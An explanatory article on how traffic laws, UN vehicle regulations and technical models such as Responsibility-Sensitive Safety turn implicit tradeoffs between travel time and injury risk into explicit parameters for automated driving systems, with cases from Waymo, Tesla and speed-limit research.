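# How driving standards turn implicit ethical tradeoffs into explicit parameters

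## The tradeoff in ordinary driving, and who writes the rules

Driving standards are the laws, vehicle regulations and technical documents that set out how a vehicle should behave on the road. For most of their history they addressed human drivers, who used habit and judgement to decide what the standards left open. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for a sustained period without human supervision. Its developers have to make those decisions in advance, including how much risk of hurting someone to accept for a given increase in speed.

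A van parked on a residential street can hide a child from approaching drivers. Slowing down slightly delays the people in the car and everyone behind, while keeping the same speed puts the risk on a child who gains nothing from the time saved. Both the delay and the risk are small. Passing fifty metres of kerb at 20 mph instead of 30 takes just under two seconds longer, and on most days no child steps out. Whether or not they slow down, most drivers could not say at what rate they have just traded seconds against injuries.

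Driving software has to determine a speed for passing the van. An engineer may specify the speed directly or write a formula for it, and the formula's result will depend heavily on its assumptions about what the child might do. Or the engineer may train a driving policy, a program that turns sensor readings into steering and braking. The speed at which the policy passes the van implies a value for the tradeoff, even if nobody chose one.

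Something close to this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days later. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, as reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

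The posted limit is a poor guide to whether 17 mph was acceptable. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, a summary of the federal crash investigators' first findings by the local outlet Santa Monica Next, places the crash about 40 feet past the point where the limit rises from 15 to 25 mph. The car was therefore well under the limit where it hit the child, but the same speed would have been over the limit 40 feet, or about 1.6 seconds, earlier. NHTSA is examining more broadly whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, with adherence to posted limits as only one of the factors.

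NHTSA also estimates that 3,067 vehicles run the same generation of Waymo's system. A developer's choice applies to the whole fleet, unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one car at a time. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) says that people settle such conflicts intuitively, case by case, while automated vehicles "must encode these trade-offs systematically across all vehicles".

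### Traffic codes, vehicle regulations and technical standards

A traffic code is the law and official guidance on how road users must behave. Legislatures write the core of it, police and courts enforce it, and it binds everyone on the road. Traffic codes are largely left to individual countries or states. The European Union has common rules for approving fully automated vehicles, but member states remain free to regulate how those vehicles operate in traffic. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes a similar split in the United States, where federal authority covers vehicle design and the states are the main regulators of what automated vehicles do on public roads. For the parked van, a traffic code typically provides a speed limit and some general duty of care.

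Vehicle regulations apply to manufacturers. In much of the world, a regulator must check a vehicle design against a technical regulation and approve it before the vehicle can be sold, a process called type approval. The main international forum for these regulations is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva. Governments vote there, and carmakers and technology companies attend.

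WP.29 issues its rules for automated driving under two of the treaties it administers. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer that wins approval in one country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks, though any government may decline to apply a given regulation. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which do not explicitly address fully driverless systems.

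UN Regulation 157 (R157), one of the two UN regulations that matter most here, covers automated lane keeping systems. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) limits these systems to speeds of 130 km/h or less, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties that apply it.

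UN Regulation 185 (R185) covers automated driving systems in general, on roads from motorways to complex city streets and in vehicles from light quadricycles to heavy lorries. WP.29 voted for it on 24 June 2026, but it cannot enter into force before late January 2027.

Several reports give an earlier date for R185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to enter into force in roughly one month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated the estimate on 8 July, but the treaty procedure makes that impossible. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of that period and take effect the same day. Until then it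 is formally a draft, with its number still in square brackets. In an interview in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, secretary of the WP.29 working party responsible for the text, also gave January 2027 as the date.

R157, the first UN regulation for automated driving, could leave the parked-van question alone because a child almost never comes out from behind a parked van on a motorway, but R185 has to address it. R157 started with a ceiling of 60 km/h, and the amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* shows that the ceiling rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, when lane changes were also added. The regulation still covers the same kind of road. Both kinds of vehicle regulation also rely on the traffic code. R157 requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, so laws written for people become design requirements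 for software.

Technical standards come from committees of engineers at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, and sometimes from single companies. They aren't binding on their own, but they gain force when a regulator cites them, a customer writes them into a contract, or a court treats them as evidence of good practice. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several as foundations of the field, including ISO 26262 on functional safety and UL 4600 on the safety of autonomous products, but describes them as hard to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data.

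A supplier's formula can start to become a norm without any legislature voting on it. In 2017 Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe distances, proper responses and responsibility for crashes. Mobileye's promotional page *RSS Explained* (2019) reported that the Chinese company Baidu had built RSS into its driving platform, and that a standards body under China's transport ministry had approved a proposal to use it as the framework for a coming safety standard. The standard itself had not yet been issued.

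### Numbers, descriptions and trained preferences

These texts differ in how openly they state a tradeoff, and the differences do not closely match who wrote them. The most explicit form is a number. R157 defines an "imminent collision risk" as one that the vehicle cannot escape by braking at less than 5 m/s², a rate that takes 18 km/h off its speed every second. Under the regulation, a manoeuvre counts as an emergency only when that risk exists. The threshold was a choice, and because it is written down, anyone can read it, argue for 4 or 6 m/s² instead, and propose an amendment.

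A requirement that describes behaviour is looser than one that sets a number. The same regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users to minimise risk when critical situations could arise. It gives pedestrians as an example, although the system may only run where pedestrians are banned. NHTSA's "appropriate caution" is another such description. Whoever builds the vehicle still has to choose a number, and whoever approves or investigates the vehicle has to judge that choice.

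Mobileye distinguishes explicit driving rules, such as speed limits, from implicit ones that rest on common sense, and presents RSS as a way to turn the implicit rules into formulas. The translation was still incomplete in the company's 2019 explanation, where the rule about parked cars is a sentence telling the vehicle to be cautious where it cannot see. Numbers and descriptions can also cover the same behaviour at different levels. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a catalogue of driving behaviours and places it one level above RSS, which it assigns to manoeuvre and control. Thresholds from RSS could then fill in the catalogue's details.

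A preference is least explicit when software learns it through training. A policy trained on recordings of human driving will slow for parked vans roughly as much as the recorded drivers did, and will carry over their tradeoff between time and risk. If the developer instead trains the policy by reward in simulation, the reward will have numerical weights for making progress and avoiding collisions, but none of them sets the speed for passing a van, which emerges from the training.

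An outsider could estimate the implicit tradeoff rate by running the software past thousands of simulated vans and recording what it does. This would show how the software behaves but not why, and the next update might change that behaviour. Real vehicles often combine trained preferences with explicit formulas. Mobileye, for example, describes RSS as a layer separate from the AI that makes driving decisions, so a formula limits how far the vehicle can act on a trained preference.

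R185 moves away from numerical rules even as the technology matures. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

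The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it, and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. That is probably sensible for city driving, where no committee could list every street. But it means the manufacturer will often set the value for the parked van, and a regulator will review the argument for it.

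### Value alignment and liability allocation

Writing a tradeoff down can serve two different purposes, value alignment and liability allocation. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with the values of the people it serves and affects. In the van example, those people include the passengers, the drivers behind, the child and the child's parents, and alignment depends on whether they could accept the car's speed. Liability allocation means deciding in advance whether the passenger, the owner, the company running the service or the manufacturer must answer or pay when harm occurs.

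Liability and the choice of speed can be settled separately. A 25 mph limit may help a court decide whether a car doing 17 was at fault, but it doesn't show that 17 was the right speed near a school at drop-off. A company could also pick a speed that the whole neighbourhood approves of before anyone has settled who pays if something goes wrong. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, responded to the UN vote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It asked that responsibility not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. A manufacturer could meet that demand without changing the speed at which its car passes the van.

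### Why the parked van matters more than the trolley problem

Public discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly been about the trolley problem rather than ordinary driving. In this thought experiment from moral philosophy, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. In the automotive version, a car that can no longer stop must hit one person or another. The MIT Moral Machine project put dilemmas like this to people around the world and found large cultural differences in their answers.

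Suryana and colleagues address the objection that vehicles will seldom face such a choice, while they face small conflicts of interest all the time. One of their examples is a crosswalk with a poor view, where slowing down protects pedestrians but delays traffic. They consider the crash scenarios that regulators test, such as a car cutting in ahead, ethically straightforward because everyone involved benefits if the vehicle avoids the collision. At the crosswalk, as with the van, an action that benefits one party disadvantages another.

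To see which considerations belong in such decisions, the researchers interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Each watched a scene in which an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the lines. The researchers concluded that a vehicle should be able to depart from a rule, within limits and with a justification, where strict compliance would undermine the values at stake. A sample of 18 experts, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and referrals, doesn't represent the public or cyclists. The interviews do show that an everyday manoeuvre can require a tradeoff among safety, law, convenience and comfort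 even when no crash is imminent.

Dilemmas still matter, because a large enough fleet will eventually meet rare events, and fleets are growing. The International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035, up from about 8,000 in China and the United States in 2025. But ordinary choices are more common and come earlier. A car passing the van slowly can usually stop when the child appears, so the speed it chose a few seconds earlier largely determines whether it faces a dilemma.

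## Speed limits and open-ended duties in traffic codes

A speed limit is the traffic code's plainest rule about how fast a car may go. It also implies a tradeoff between travel time and deaths, though few legislators would describe it that way. A higher limit saves a little time for a great many people and kills some of them, so anyone who can measure both effects can calculate how many hours are saved for each additional death.

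### How crashes vary with speed

Researchers usually estimate the deaths with the power model, which Göran Nilsson, a Swedish road safety researcher, proposed in 1981. It predicts the number of crashes after a change in the average speed of traffic:

Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁ ÷ V₀)ⁿ

Y₀ and Y₁ are the numbers of crashes before and after the change, V₀ and V₁ are the average speeds, and n is an exponent that rises with the severity of the crashes. *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* (2010) gives the original values of n as 2 for crashes that injure or kill anyone, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure, and 4 for fatal crashes. A 5% cut in average speed therefore reduces fatal crashes by about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) and crashes that injure or kill anyone by about 10% (1 − 0.95²).

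Nilsson derived the exponents from physics, and early data roughly agreed with them. Cars have since become much safer, which might have made speed matter less. To find out, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, pooled studies with data from after 2000. They kept only cases where the speed limit or its enforcement had changed, because speed humps alter the road as well as the speed. The relationship turned out to be at least as strong as before. Their best exponents are 5.5 for the number of people killed and 3.9 for injury crashes, so a 5% cut in speed would prevent about 25% of deaths and 18% of injury crashes. (The 5.5 doesn't replace Nilsson's 4 like for like. Deaths rise faster than fatal crashes, because a faster crash also tends to kill more of the people in it.)

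They suggest that better cars may explain the increase. An older car might have crashed at both 55 and 50 km/h, while a car with stability control and emergency brake assistance might just avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. By the same reasoning, a few km/h could matter even more for an ADS that reacts quickly and brakes hard.

These exponents rest on only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, whereas earlier reviews had several hundred. An exponential formula also fits the data very well:

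Y₁ = Y₀ × e^(β(V₁ − V₀))

Here β is about 0.08 per km/h for deaths. In the power model only the proportional change in speed matters, so going from 90 to 60 km/h and going from 30 to 20 km/h both prevent about 89% of deaths. In the exponential model the absolute change matters, and the same two reductions prevent about 91% and 55%. The two formulas give similar estimates for fast roads but very different ones for the residential street with the van, where speeds are lower than almost all of those in the data.

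Both formulas describe the average speed of traffic, but a developer chooses the speed of particular vehicles. Elvik and colleagues therefore reanalysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars that crashed and cars that did not. The resulting curve had the same shape, though it was perhaps slightly flatter. The studies did not control for who was driving, so part of the effect may come from risky drivers rather than from speed.

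### The value of a life implied by a higher limit

Economists express a tradeoff between money and small risks of death as the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A government that raises a speed limit accepts deaths in exchange for time rather than money, but economists can use an hourly wage to convert the time into money.

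*Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) uses an unusually clean natural experiment. In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national maximum of 55 mph to save fuel rather than to improve safety. In 1987 it let states post 65 mph, but only on rural interstates, and forty states did so immediately. Ashenfelter and Greenstone had usable data for 21 of them and for seven states that kept the lower limit.

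They could compare rural interstates where the limit rose to 65 mph with those where it stayed at 55, and also with urban interstates and other rural highways in the same states, where the limit could not change. A simple correlation between speeds and deaths would have misled them. As they explain in a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), people slow down when a road is dangerous, for instance in bad weather, so speed and deaths look almost unrelated in the raw data. They therefore used only the differences in speed caused by the change in the law.

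The higher limit raised actual speeds by about 2 mph, or 3.5%, and fatality rates by roughly 35%, well above what the power model predicts for so small a change in speed. For each additional death, travellers saved about 125,000 hours, or a little over 14 years. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. This figure is an upper bound on the value that a state adopting the higher limit placed on a life, since the state must have valued the hours saved more than the life lost. The data do not show how much smaller a time saving it would have accepted.

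Treating $1.54 million as society's choice also requires assuming that legislators knew what they were trading and that their decision matched the preferences of a driver and voter near the middle. Ashenfelter and Greenstone state both assumptions and, in support, cite a widely circulated 1984 report on the effects of the 55 mph limit and note that none of the states reversed its decision. The evidence for individual states is much weaker. The estimates range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas, which makes no sense as a value of life, to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and sampling error could account for the entire spread.

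The more serious problem is that the calculation left out some people's costs. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) studied the speed limit increases of 1987 and 1996 in California, Oregon and Washington, and counted non-fatal crashes, fuel, pollution and health as well as time and deaths. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal crashes by 34% to 60%. Carbon monoxide near the affected freeways rose by 14% to 24%, and the fetal death rate rose by 9%. Raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph cost society two to seven times what it gained.

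Many drivers still benefited from the higher limit. Van Benthem estimates that driving faster was worthwhile for anyone who valued a life at $6.0 million or less. For society as a whole, the higher limit was worthwhile only at $0.9 million or less, or $2.0 million or less excluding the uncertain effects on adult health. The thresholds differ because faster driving harms other people, including some who live beside the freeway and saved no time. A majority of drivers could therefore vote for the higher limit, knowing exactly how it affected them, and the result would still be a poor guide to what everyone affected would accept.

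It would also be inconsistent with federal practice. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's upper bound is about $3 million in 2025 prices. Part of the gap reflects rising incomes, which the department adjusts for. Even so, a federal analyst who applied the official figure to the 1987 decision would probably have advised against it.

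### Two ways to choose the number

American traffic engineers have traditionally set speed limits by measuring the speeds of cars in free-flowing traffic, finding the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed, and posting a limit close to it. The rationale for this 85th percentile method is that most people drive sensibly, and that a limit most people would break is hard to enforce. In effect, each driver's speed reflects an unspoken tradeoff between safety and travel time, and the engineers turn one of the faster choices into an explicit limit.

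The method reproduces the gap that van Benthem measured, because drivers choose speeds that suit themselves. The speed survey leaves out people on foot. The method can also raise limits repeatedly, because a higher limit leads to faster traffic, and the next survey then supports a still higher limit. Under the 2023 edition of the federal manual on traffic signs, engineers should also consider factors such as pedestrian activity and crash history.

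The Safe System method, which grew out of Swedish and Dutch road safety policy in the 1990s, bases speed limits on what the human body can survive. Engineers identify which kinds of collision a road makes possible and how fast each can be before it is likely to kill. The conventional limits are about 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where they can hit each other side-on, and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. A road can have a higher limit if its design prevents those collisions, for example with a central barrier.

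This reverses the burden of proof, since an engineer who wants faster traffic has to change the road first. The method still involves a tradeoff. The risk of death rises gradually with speed, so someone has to set the threshold by picking an acceptable probability of death, often about one in ten. The thresholds also refer to the speed at impact, which is much lower than the limit if the driver brakes in time but not if the driver is looking at a phone.

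On 17 September 2023, the Welsh government lowered the default speed limit to 20 mph (32 km/h) on restricted roads, which are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets with street lighting. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that the share of roads with a 20 mph limit rose from 2% to 37%. Because so many roads changed limits, the report counts collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads together, using four-quarter averages. These collisions fell by 22.5% between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024. On comparable roads, collisions fell by 4.7% in England and rose by 1.5% in Scotland. Collisions on other Welsh roads barely changed.

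The number of people killed or seriously injured on the 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 11.0%, or by 17.4% after a correction for one police force that had changed how it records injuries. In the third quarter of 2025, collisions on these roads were 33% lower than in the same quarter of 2023, according to the Welsh Government.

How much of this is due to the limit remains uncertain. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer* recommends using three years of collision data on either side of the change, and warns readers to be sceptical of confident claims about cause. No official figures exist for traffic volume by speed limit, so less driving might explain some of the fall. The contrast with England and with other Welsh roads makes it hard to believe the limit had no effect. The final official evaluation is due in 2029.

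Elvik and colleagues' exponent implies that a fall of only about 6% in average speed is enough to cut injury crashes by 22.5%, although the posted limit had fallen by a third wherever the default applied. In the American studies, raising the posted limit by 10 mph likewise raised traffic speeds by only 2 to 4 mph. All the measured effects of speed limits depend on human drivers treating a limit as one influence among several. A fleet that obeyed every limit exactly would change its speed by the full 10 mph wherever the limit was what held it back, so the same posted limit would trade travel time against lives at a different rate.

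### Duties without a number

Traffic codes also limit speed without giving a number. California's basic speed law prohibits driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the weather, visibility, traffic and road, whatever the posted limit. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should go slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

Drivers do break such duties, sometimes fatally. Frith and Tate, two engineers at the consultancy WSP, report that drivers going too fast for the conditions contributed to 104 crashes that killed 114 people in New Zealand in 2022. Some of those drivers may have been under the speed limit.

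The British rule looks almost ready to program, but the developer has to supply the delay before the car starts braking, t seconds, and the rate at which it then slows, a. From a speed of v, the car needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop. With 15 metres of clear road and braking at 7 m/s², the highest speed that satisfies the rule is about 20 mph if the delay is one second, and between 25 and 26 mph if it is half a second. The words "well within" also call for a margin, but the Highway Code doesn't specify its size.

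The parked van is harder, because the lane beside it is visibly clear and the danger is in the space behind it. If the developer assumes that a child is about to run out from there, the car must always be able to stop before reaching the child, so it has to slow towards walking pace as it draws level with the van. If the developer counts only the visible lane, the rule hardly slows the car. Careful people drive at a speed between these two, and the traffic code leaves the choice of speed to them.

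An open-ended duty to drive at a reasonable speed works tolerably well for human drivers. A police officer or a court looks at one incident afterwards and decides whether the speed was reasonable given the weather and the street. The developer of an ADS must instead decide in advance what speed is reasonable on every street, and an investigator can later ask to see those decisions.

### Enforcement tolerances

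Even numerical limits are not applied exactly. Police forces in Britain have generally not acted against drivers until they exceed a limit by 10% plus 2 mph, or 24 mph on a 20 mph road. The Office for Statistics Regulation also gives 24 mph as the UK threshold, and reports that enforcement in Wales currently starts at 26 mph. Official monitoring of the Welsh policy counts a driver doing 24 mph as complying with the 20 mph limit.

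Some leeway in enforcing speed limits is reasonable because speedometers and speed cameras have errors, and prosecuting everyone who drifts 1 mph over would use up police time and public patience. Regular drivers learn roughly where the enforcement threshold is, and many drive up to it, although the law doesn't permit this.

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked in a joint consultation on automated vehicles whether an ADS should ever be allowed to exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police then accepted. They asked similar questions about mounting the pavement and edging through a crowd of pedestrians. A human driver never has to answer the speeding question explicitly, but a developer must program a maximum speed, such as 20 or 24 mph in a 20 mph zone.

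One can argue for some flexibility in applying speed limits. A car that holds exactly to the limit while everyone else drives a little faster is more likely to be tailgated and overtaken. One that brakes sharply where a lower limit begins may surprise the driver behind. Letting a car briefly exceed the limit to finish overtaking could be safer than forbidding it.

A standing allowance is much harder to justify. An ADS measures its speed accurately, so the part of the tolerance meant for measurement error doesn't apply to it. If all traffic went at 24 mph instead of 20, the exponential crash model would predict about 1.7 times as many deaths, and the power model about 2.7 times as many. Both predictions extrapolate below the speeds in the data, and neither model describes automated cars. But a tolerance built into the software of a whole fleet is in effect a higher speed limit that no legislature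 has debated.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act sets no figure for this risk. Somebody will still have to decide what is acceptable, and whether an infraction that the developer planned counts the same as one caused by a misread sign.

Public opinion offers only limited guidance. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops about a self-driving city bus. Workshop participants felt strongly that such vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. Survey respondents wanted the vehicle to break a rule if the alternative was injuring someone. These views are easy to reconcile if the exception covers only emergencies, but it would then not allow the vehicle to drive routinely at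 24 mph.

Another broadly supported principle was that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time. No bus could follow that literally, since it could always be a little safer by going a little slower. Participants presumably meant unreasonable risks, so the principle depends on the same undefined word that California uses.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises, so in its ordinary form it is not an ADS. An early version had a setting that let the car pass a stop sign without stopping. Many American drivers do this at quiet junctions, although the law requires a complete stop.

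The engineers had to define a quiet junction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists the seven conditions they chose:

- the driver had enabled the function in the profile settings;
- the car was approaching an intersection where every road has a stop sign;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
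- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road entering the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

This puts a fairly cautious version of an informal human habit in writing. The 5.6 mph figure is 9 km/h, so someone probably picked a whole number in metric units. The list still depends on words such as "relevant" and "sufficient", and on the car's ability to detect a cyclist. A full stop would give the system and the person supervising it another second or two to notice a cyclist the system had missed.

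In early 2022 Tesla recalled the affected cars and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* acknowledged that entering such an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of collision, and said the company knew of no crashes or injuries from it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, but the conditions permitted nearly three times that speed.

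Musk may have been right that the manoeuvre was safe most of the time. NHTSA responded that federal law prohibits selling vehicles with safety defects, and the recall treated the setting as a defect even though it worked as designed. A police officer can ignore a driver who creeps past a stop sign on an empty street, but a regulator has much less discretion to ignore a violation that a document specifies to a tenth of a mile per hour. Writing the habit down made it possible to discuss whether the habit was reasonable, but also made it almost impossible to keep.

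A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software, partly because the system did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). The notice also listed examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections, again including failure to come to a complete stop.

### Selectable speed profiles

Tesla has since offered drivers a choice of driving styles, and in October 2025 it added one called Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as saying the mode has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile. Some drivers reported on social media that cars in the new mode exceeded posted speed limits.

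A profile like this lets the person in the car choose a tradeoff between time and risk without seeing how much risk they accept for the time saved. *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (vindecoder.site, 2025) reproduces an October 2025 complaint to NHTSA in which an owner wrote that version 13 of FSD had let drivers cap their speed at, for example, 10% or 15% above the limit. According to the owner, the Standard profile in version 14 no longer had that option and often sped on highways. This is a single unverified complaint, but if it is accurate, Tesla replaced an explicit parameter that the driver controlled with an implicit one that Tesla controls.

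NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information about Mad Max. It added that the person at the wheel is fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic law (Carrier Management, 2025). Drivers were also supervising, and responsible for, the cars that rolled through stop signs in 2022, but Tesla still recalled those cars.

NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. Most of the violations involved red lights or moves into the wrong lane. Because the driver is legally in charge, the agency focused on whether the driver had enough time to step in when the car did something unexpected. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which set out the agency's detailed questions that December, defines the alleged defect as a faulty response to signals, signs or lane markings.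 That definition could cover speed limit signs, but the examples given are red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings, not speeding.

In January 2026 NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for parts of its reply to 23 February, after the company reported that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations.

A newer case concerns cars without a supervising driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The agency estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's opening summary lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether the allegation justifies a full investigation.

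NHTSA said of Mad Max that a human behind the wheel is responsible for keeping to the speed limit. It cannot say the same of the Robotaxi software, which it describes as an automated driving system. If the cars did speed past schools, the software may have failed to detect that the school zone was active, or it may have detected this and exceeded the limit anyway, because an engineer set a margin above the limit or because it learned to speed from human drivers. The videos could establish how fast the cars went, but only Tesla's records could show the cause.

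## Following distance as a formula

Traffic codes are even vaguer about the gap between cars than about speed. Most require drivers to leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly, and driving instructors add a rule of thumb. In Britain and America it is usually a two-second gap, while in Germany it is half the speedometer reading in metres, so a driver doing 100 km/h leaves 50 metres. A longer gap reduces the risk of a rear-end crash, which can injure people in both cars, but it uses up road space, and on a busy motorway another car will probably move into it.

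Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model includes a formula for following distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive it from basic mechanics and four assumptions about how drivers respond and brake. They present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They start from the common belief that a driver who hits someone from behind is at fault.

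### Deriving the minimum distance

Two cars are driving in the same lane, the rear one at speed v and the front one at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the driver behind should reasonably expect. It travels another v_f²/(2b_max) metres before it stops.

In the worst case, the rear car accelerates from speed v at a rate a throughout its response time of ρ seconds. It covers vρ + ½aρ² metres and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking the model allows it, and needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) metres to stop.

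The rear car avoids a crash if its whole stopping distance is less than the initial gap plus the distance the front car covers. The minimum safe gap is therefore:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The derivation compares only the cars' stopping positions, which is enough as long as b_min is smaller than b_max. In that case, once the cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the cars are closest either at the start or at the end.

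| Parameter | What it assumes | Effect of a higher value | Whom a higher value favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | How long the rear car takes to start braking | Longer gap | People in both cars, at the expense of traffic flow |
| a | How fast the rear car may be speeding up in the meantime | Longer gap | The same people, at the same expense |
| b_min | How hard the rear car will brake, at the least | Shorter gap | Anyone who wants the traffic to move, though the rear car must be able to brake that hard |
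| b_max | How hard the front car will brake, at the most | Longer gap | The front driver, who can brake harder without breaking the rule |

Most drivers are in front of one car and behind another, so these choices don't set one fixed group of people against another, unlike the choice of speed past a parked van. Heavy lorries are a partial exception because they brake less well than cars, which makes a high b_min harder for them to meet.

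### A motorway lane at 108 km/h

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² (a) for one second before it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 31.5 metres before braking and about 136 metres while braking. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² (b_max) and covers about 56 metres. The minimum gap is the difference, about 111 metres.

A rear car that responds faster and brakes harder needs a much smaller gap. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², the gap falls to about 42 metres. If the formula also caps the front car's braking at 6 m/s², it shrinks to about 23 metres.

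The gap also affects how many cars a lane can carry. Each car takes up its own length, say 5 metres, plus the gap of d metres in front of it, so at a speed of v metres per second, 3,600 × v ÷ (d + 5) cars pass a point each hour.

| ρ | b_min | b_max | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 | 930 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 | 2,310 |
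| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 23 m | 0.8 | 3,850 |

A busy motorway lane of human drivers carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour. The first set of values would halve that and the last would nearly double it, although each set sounds reasonable and the formula is the same.

The step from 111 to 42 metres depends on engineering. If the rear car can respond in half a second and brake at 6 m/s², nobody gives up any safety. In the step from 42 to 23 metres, the rear car stays the same, and the extra capacity comes from assuming that the driver in front will not brake very hard. If that driver does brake at 8 m/s², then in the formula's worst case the rear car hits the front car at a closing speed of about 39 km/h.

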